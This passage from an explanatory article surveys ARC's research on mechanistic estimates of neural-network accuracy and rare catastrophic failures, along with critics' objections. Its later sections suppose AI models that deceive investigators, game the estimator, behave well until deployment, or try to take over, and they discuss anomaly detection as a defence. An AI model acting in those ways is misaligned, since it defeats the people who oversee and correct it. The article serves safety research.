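Outside software for these networks doesn't meet the test either. The toolkit *candle-mi 0.1.8* has a function for surprise accounting, but it relies on sampling. It runs the network on random inputs, drawn uniformly between −3 and 3 instead of from a Gaussian, and counts how often a user-supplied prediction function gives the same answer. The only prediction function in the code returns the correct answer to the task. A later version, *candle-mi 0.1.9*, labels neurons by correlating their activations with known signals such as the running maximum. This quickly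 finds candidate explanations, but ARC's test requires deriving such relations from the weights.

The two comment threads and the toolkit show that people can find a good deal of readable structure in the network and still be unable to estimate its accuracy. They represent too little effort to show that the problem is unsolvable.

### Readable explanations and accurate numbers

ARC says that an explanation of a trained network "amounts to a mechanistic estimate of the model's loss" (the measure of error that training minimises). By that definition, the explanation doesn't have to be readable by humans. ARC calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not "interpretability".

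Other researchers ask for an algorithm that people can understand. Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026) is a puzzle in which participants reverse-engineer two small transformers that find the largest number in a list. Both networks are 100% accurate, so predicting their accuracy would not test an explanation, because anyone who knows the task can guess it without looking at the weights. In an earlier challenge, Stephen Casper asked people to recover the secret rule that a transformer had learned for labelling its inputs. According to *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, he marked it as solved only with an asterisk, because the solvers argued that finding pseudocode for the rule would be intractable instead of providing it. ARC's standard does not require pseudocode, so a network like that could still have a satisfactory explanation.

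Researchers also disagree about which facts deserve an explanation. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) argues that studying a single network risks describing accidents of one training run. He looks instead for compact parts of the computation that are necessary and sufficient for the task and recur across separately trained networks. But those accidents matter for estimating failures. The ten-weight network's algorithm is to pick the smaller number, which would give 100% accuracy, but its actual error rate depends entirely on how far the coefficients in two pieces happen to be from equal.

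Another option is to build networks that are readable from the start. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) reports on networks that Claude Opus 5.5 built for 17 tasks. Researchers described each network in at most 200 words and had it rebuilt twice from the description. On the 13 algorithmic tasks, all the rebuilt networks and the control networks were 100% accurate, so these tasks do not show how much the descriptions helped. The result also does not cover networks whose weights come from ordinary training, such as *AlgZoo*'s.

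For estimation, ARC has the stronger case. The account of running maxima is clear and largely correct, but only the comparison with sampling shows how much of the network's behaviour it leaves out. Readable explanations have other uses, such as helping ARC build more accurate networks by hand, and they may matter most where a numerical estimate is hardest to check. Researchers can check an estimate of 95.3% against a sample, but not a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁸. For that, they would have to rely on the method's record on easier cases or on an argument they can follow.

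## What large trained models would require

The largest network in *AlgZoo* has 1,408 weights, while large language models have billions. ARC has a plan for estimating how often such a model would fail catastrophically, but most parts of it do not exist yet. The Alignment Research Center describes four main steps:

1. Watch the model's training and record structure as it forms.
2. Turn the record into an explanation that an estimator can use.
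3. Combine the explanation with a description of the inputs the model will receive, and estimate the probability of a catastrophic output.
4. Train the model to lower that estimate.

The plan also needs a definition of catastrophe. ARC suggests building the catastrophe detector described earlier from several existing models, which would investigate each output at length. The detector may be too slow to run on every output during deployment, so ARC wants to estimate how often it would flag one.

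### Structure that training adds

Training can make particular high-order cumulants large, which breaks the main assumption of cumulant propagation. Suppose neurons a, b and c are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a and b are independent. A neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(a + b + c − 2), which is 1 when all three are +1 and 0 otherwise.

| Relation between the neurons | Means and covariances | Third-order cumulant κ[a, b, c] | Average output |
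|---|---|---|---|
| c is independent of a and b | All means and covariances are 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
| c = ab | The same | 1 | 1/4 |
| c = −ab | The same | −1 | 0 |

An estimator that tracks only means and covariances gives the same answer in all three cases. Tracking every third-order cumulant would distinguish them, but a trained network might depend on a relation among ten neurons. A layer of 256 neurons contains nearly 3 × 10¹⁷ groups of ten, so the estimator needs a way to select the ones that matter.

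Wu and colleagues suggest splitting the weights into a structured part, which training shaped to lower the loss, and a part that the estimator can treat as random. The transformers described earlier, which find the largest number in their input, have attention weights that split roughly this way, into one dominant component and remainders that look like noise. An estimator could calculate the dominant component's effect exactly and assume the noise cancels out.

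The Alignment Research Center describes a similar idea, in which the explanation specifies a distribution and the trained weights look like a typical random draw from it. Such an explanation would also compress the weights. ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated. For example, a model might start by applying a one-way function to its own weights, which is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The useful structure might then be in the function's output, and a compressed description of the weights would miss it.

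A very short description can also be too slow to use. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, had no training data, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine its weights. But recovering the weights from this short description means repeating the training. The Alignment Research Center suggests that an explanation might instead be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. It calls many of its ideas about structure "half-baked".

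### A network with one trained layer

ARC's first serious attempt at trained weights concerns a network with one very wide hidden layer. The first layer's weights are random, and training sets only the second layer's weights, v. Before the final activation function, the network computes

f(x) = v₁φ(w₁·x) + v₂φ(w₂·x) + ... ,

where φ is the activation function and each w is the weight vector of one hidden neuron. The inputs are standard Gaussians.

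If v were random too, f would be a sum of many small, unrelated contributions and close to Gaussian. But training can set v so that f approximates, for example, the product of three inputs. This product has mean 0 and variance 1, like a standard Gaussian, but its average fourth power is 27 instead of 3. The largest cumulants may therefore not be the low-order ones, so ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work here.

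ARC instead approximates f by a polynomial in the inputs and gives the estimator the polynomial's Hermite coefficients as the explanation. According to ARC, the coefficients fit within the permitted length if the equivalent number of sampled runs is smaller than the number of hidden neurons. The estimator calculates the cumulants of f from the coefficients. With one input and f = ax + b(x² − 1), the variance is a² + 2b² and the third cumulant is 6a²b + 8b³. Each term corresponds to a way of linking copies of the coefficients. With many inputs, the coefficients form large arrays and the sum has infinitely many terms.

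If the hidden layer is far larger than the input, the algorithm has enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. Otherwise, it has to identify which terms are negligible. ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on this in 2025. It also believes it can learn the coefficients during the training that determines v. ARC acknowledges that the finished algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice. The method would also cover only one trained layer with Gaussian inputs.

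### Weights that reveal nothing

Even a good format for explanations would not guarantee that anyone could find an explanation by studying the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling a program so that it still works but its code is unreadable. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can tell in a practical amount of time which one was scrambled, even if one was clear and the other tangled. The Alignment Research Center describes this as hiding everything except the program's input-output behaviour, a somewhat stronger claim than the formal guarantee.

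A neural network is a program, so someone could in principle scramble it to hide its structure without changing its behaviour. Sampling would work as well as before, but a method that relies on finding structure in the weights might fail. The matching sampling principle could still hold, because it requires only that a suitable explanation exists. The original program might provide one, though nobody could recover it from the scrambled weights.

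ARC proposes recording the structure while training creates it. The estimator would receive each fact that the model learns. For example, if the model learned that a new refrigerant destroys the ozone layer, the estimator could use that fact to count the damage as part of a catastrophe. ARC accepts that this loosely amounts to training a second model that is known to be honest.

If the explaining algorithm takes as much computation as training, it doubles the total. It also has to run from the start of training. A developer that builds its products on an old base model would have no record of that model's training. According to a researcher who left ARC in January 2025, this could make the plan unworkable, and ARC might have to ask the developer to train a new model from scratch.

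Obfuscation is a worst case, and the argument does not show that ordinary training scrambles networks. ARC's partial account of the 432-weight network is weak evidence that training does not scramble networks completely, at least small ones.

### Inputs without a formula

The calculations for random networks start from a known input distribution, but a chatbot's developer has only examples of past questions. ARC proposes to learn the input distribution from these examples while still analysing the model from its weights.

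Sampling can be used for the inputs. The Alignment Research Center argues that the inputs and the model carry different risks. Training has optimised the model to look good to people and may have taught it to fool them, but nothing has optimised users' questions in that way, unless someone has tampered with the data. Some facts about the inputs, such as the share of users who want help with homework, can also only be found by measurement.

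ARC's simplest example has one input x, drawn from a Gaussian with known variance 1 and unknown mean μ. The task is to estimate the average of a function f(x) from T samples of x. Plain sampling averages f over the samples, and its mean squared error is the variance of f(x) divided by T. The alternative is to estimate μ by averaging the samples, then calculate the average of f for a Gaussian with that estimated mean.

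Let g(m) be the average of f when the mean is m, and let g′ be the slope of g. The estimate of μ has a mean squared error of 1/T. A small error in this estimate changes g by about g′(μ) times that error, so the alternative has a mean squared error of about g′(μ)²/T. The slope g′(μ) equals the covariance of f(x) and x. The square of a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two variances, and x has variance 1, so g′(μ)² is at most the variance of f(x). The alternative is therefore at least as accurate as sampling for large T. The table shows the errors for μ = 0.

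| f(x) | Sampling: squared error × T | Learning the mean: squared error × T | Examples sampling needs, relative to the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | The same number |
| ReLU(x) | 0.341 | 0.25 | 1.4 times as many |
| 1 if x > 3, otherwise 0 | 0.00135 | 0.00002 | 69 times as many |
| 1 if x > 5, otherwise 0 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹² | 130,000 times as many |

The benefit is therefore small for ordinary averages and very large for rare events. An input above 5 has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. Estimating the mean from 1,000 examples gives this probability to within about 16%, even though the examples almost certainly include no input above 5.

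However, the result depends on the inputs being Gaussian. Suppose that 1% of them come from a wider Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3. The true probability of exceeding 5 is then about 1 in 2,100, and the estimate is too low by a factor of about 1,700. Plain sampling would correct this after enough examples, but the alternative would not, because the average of the examples approaches the true mean, 0, and a Gaussian with that mean exceeds 5 only about once in 3.5 million inputs.

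ARC mentions representing realistic inputs as Gaussian noise passed through a generative model with unknown parameters. In a discussion of the plan, one participant objected that this only moves the problem, because the generative model has learned from real data and needs explaining too. Another replied that the same explaining algorithm could run while the generator trains, with modest overhead. That reply assumes that the algorithm exists. ARC says it has spent very little time on unknown input distributions, though it now sees them as a series of well-defined technical questions.

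Outside ARC, Fischer and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits by propagating statistics of the inputs in each class, according to Wu and colleagues. Their implementation focused on means and covariances, so it does not address the high-order structure that ARC worries about.

### Training against an estimate

The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, runs the network on small random batches of inputs and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on each batch. An event with a probability of one in a billion and a loss of a billion adds 1 to the average loss, but a training run on a million random inputs has only a 0.1% chance of including it. If the event never appears, training does not adjust the weights to reduce its loss.

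The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes an alternative, mechanistic training, which adjusts the weights to reduce an estimate of the average loss. Suppose that failure occurs when a Gaussian value with mean 0 and standard deviation s exceeds 5. At s = 1, the failure probability is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The formula for this probability also implies that reducing s by 1% would lower it by 23%, so training could make the failure less likely without any example of it. ARC expects models trained this way to generalise differently, perhaps giving up some ordinary performance to avoid rare disasters.

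Wu and colleagues tested the idea on a small scale by training one random network to imitate another. The "teacher" had four hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the "student" had four of 8. The loss was the average squared difference between their outputs, A and B, which follows from their means, variances and covariance:

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

To calculate these, the researchers treated the two networks as a single network that receives the same input twice, and ran cumulant propagation with K = 2. They compared this with ordinary training on batches of 36 random inputs, which takes about as many FLOPs per step. Both methods ran for 256 steps.

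Mechanistic training worked, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. One possible reason is that the estimator has good guarantees only for random weights, and the student's weights stop being random as it learns. Another is that the estimate's error is systematic, so it can keep pushing the weights in the same direction, whereas the unpredictable errors from random batches partly cancel over many steps. The experiment shows that training against an estimate is possible, but it did not include a rare, harmful event, and such events are the main reason to train this way.

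An earlier experiment in Wu's thesis had a more favourable result. He trained small recurrent networks to find the second-largest number in a sequence, the same task as ARC's *AlgZoo* networks. Stochastic gradient descent can't train directly for accuracy, because a tiny change in the weights moves the boundary between right and wrong answers so slightly that almost certainly none of the answers on the sampled inputs change. The slope of accuracy estimated from the sample is therefore zero.

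The usual solution is to minimise cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right label. This can favour a less accurate classifier. With two possible labels, a classifier that gives the right label a probability of 51% on each of two inputs classifies both correctly and has an average loss of 0.67. A classifier that gives the right label 99.9% on the first input and 49% on the second classifies only the first correctly, but its average loss is 0.36.

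Wu instead trained networks to maximize a deduction-projection estimate of their accuracy, which changes smoothly with the weights. The resulting classifiers were often more accurate than those trained only with cross-entropy. He calls this the first compelling case of a deductive estimator beating traditional machine learning techniques. But training with some sampling-based estimators worked even better, so at least part of the benefit came from optimizing for accuracy directly, which can also be done with sampling.

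### Facts that have no explanation in the network

The former ARC researcher became very skeptical of the plan, mainly because of facts that a model simply learns from its data. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and no analysis of the weights can explain why. An estimator has to accept this pattern without an explanation, but it can't do the same for "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to", because that pattern might result from deception.

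Looking for explanations everywhere might also use up the search's computation before it reaches anything relevant to deception. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use its computation to rediscover Newton's theory.

One reply from ARC's side is that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. Models memorise names and learn general rules about falling objects without anyone specifying which to do, so a well-designed search for explanations might also work without such instructions. The critic answers that training only has to find whatever improves performance. Explaining why a deceptive model behaves well doesn't improve its performance, so something else would have to direct the search towards that explanation. An ARC researcher later conceded that no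 realistic application can avoid the problem, but argued that it would be easier to tackle once explanations had a precise definition.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano sets a goal of separating learning about the world from analysing the model's computation. Under that division, "Obama" would belong to the description of the data. This is a sensible response to the first half of the objection, but it leaves open how to divide the search's effort within a large model.

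### Whether explanations exist and can be found

The critic also doubts that every mathematical pattern has a short reason. A Hadamard matrix is a square array of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians conjecture that one exists for every size divisible by 4. Treating the pairs of rows as independent gives an estimate of only about 2 × 10⁻⁸ such matrices of size 16, yet repeatedly doubling a smaller matrix produces one. ARC's researchers looked for a simple argument covering every multiple of 4 and did not find one. If their principle is right, either the conjecture is false or such an argument exists but has not been found yet.

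Christiano replies that people have eventually explained essentially every surprising result of a computational experiment. He thinks neural networks are more complex than the systems in those experiments but not different in kind, and that explanations for them very likely exist.

Christiano is less confident that anyone can find these explanations with a reasonable amount of computation, and puts the chance below 50%. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* had already named this difficulty as the natural candidate for the main technical risk. One reader of Christiano's announcement called it a bet on P = NP, which would mean that any solution that is quick to check is also quick to find. Christiano replied that the two are not really related. ARC's hope is narrower, because it concerns only behaviour that a training process has already found, and allows the search for an explanation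 to take about as much computation as that process did.

### Whether the estimate would measure the right thing

Another reader objected that alignment isn't a property of a model's computation, because the same action can be helpful or harmful depending on what people wanted and what else was happening, and the weights don't contain that information. Christiano answered that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is working first on quantities with precise definitions and would later extend the method to observable events. He said his ideas for properties that lack a good definition are far from complete. An ARC researcher made a similar admission, calling the question of what to align models to the most neglected part of the agenda.

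A model could also learn to game the estimator, as it might game an ordinary test. According to Christiano, a loss that depends only on behaviour in training can't distinguish a good model from one that behaves identically in training, whereas a mechanistic estimate could also cover situations outside training. The estimator would be used to estimate a quantity such as the probability that an investigation finds something badly wrong. That estimate should rise when a model starts trying to take over, though it would not directly identify the attempt.

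This fails if the model can deceive the investigators too. ARC's proposed solution is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag outputs that look good for an unusual reason, such as footage that shows a safe vault because someone has tampered with the camera. ARC considers this optional and says nobody has managed to turn it into a precise conjecture.

Very small probabilities cause difficulties as well. To catch a model that behaves well until deployment, Wu suggests an input distribution broad enough to give every possible real situation some probability, however small. But on such a broad distribution, even a safe model might produce a bad output by accident. Wu proposes defining catastrophe so strictly that this could not happen. A further concern is that the estimator's own error could be larger than the probability it is meant to estimate. An ARC researcher has called this one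 of the most serious objections to the plan, and ARC has not published a solution.

### ARC's current plans

Christiano's personal estimate is that ARC has about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to handle real-world data, and to answer questions that sampling cannot. The former researcher's personal estimate is near zero, but the same researcher thinks the work could still produce a useful practical technique.

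In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says he will concentrate on the research agenda for the next six months, and that ARC will probably grow quickly and automate more of its research. ARC is prepared to abandon any method that does not scale as well as training. Christiano thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

As of October 2026, ARC does not appear to have published a method that competes with sampling across a broad range of trained networks. One reader of Christiano's announcement said a private program had already calculated the accuracy of the 432-weight network exactly, matching a sampled figure to six decimal places. An independent sample would need tens of billions of runs to be that precise, so both figures may have come from the same sample.
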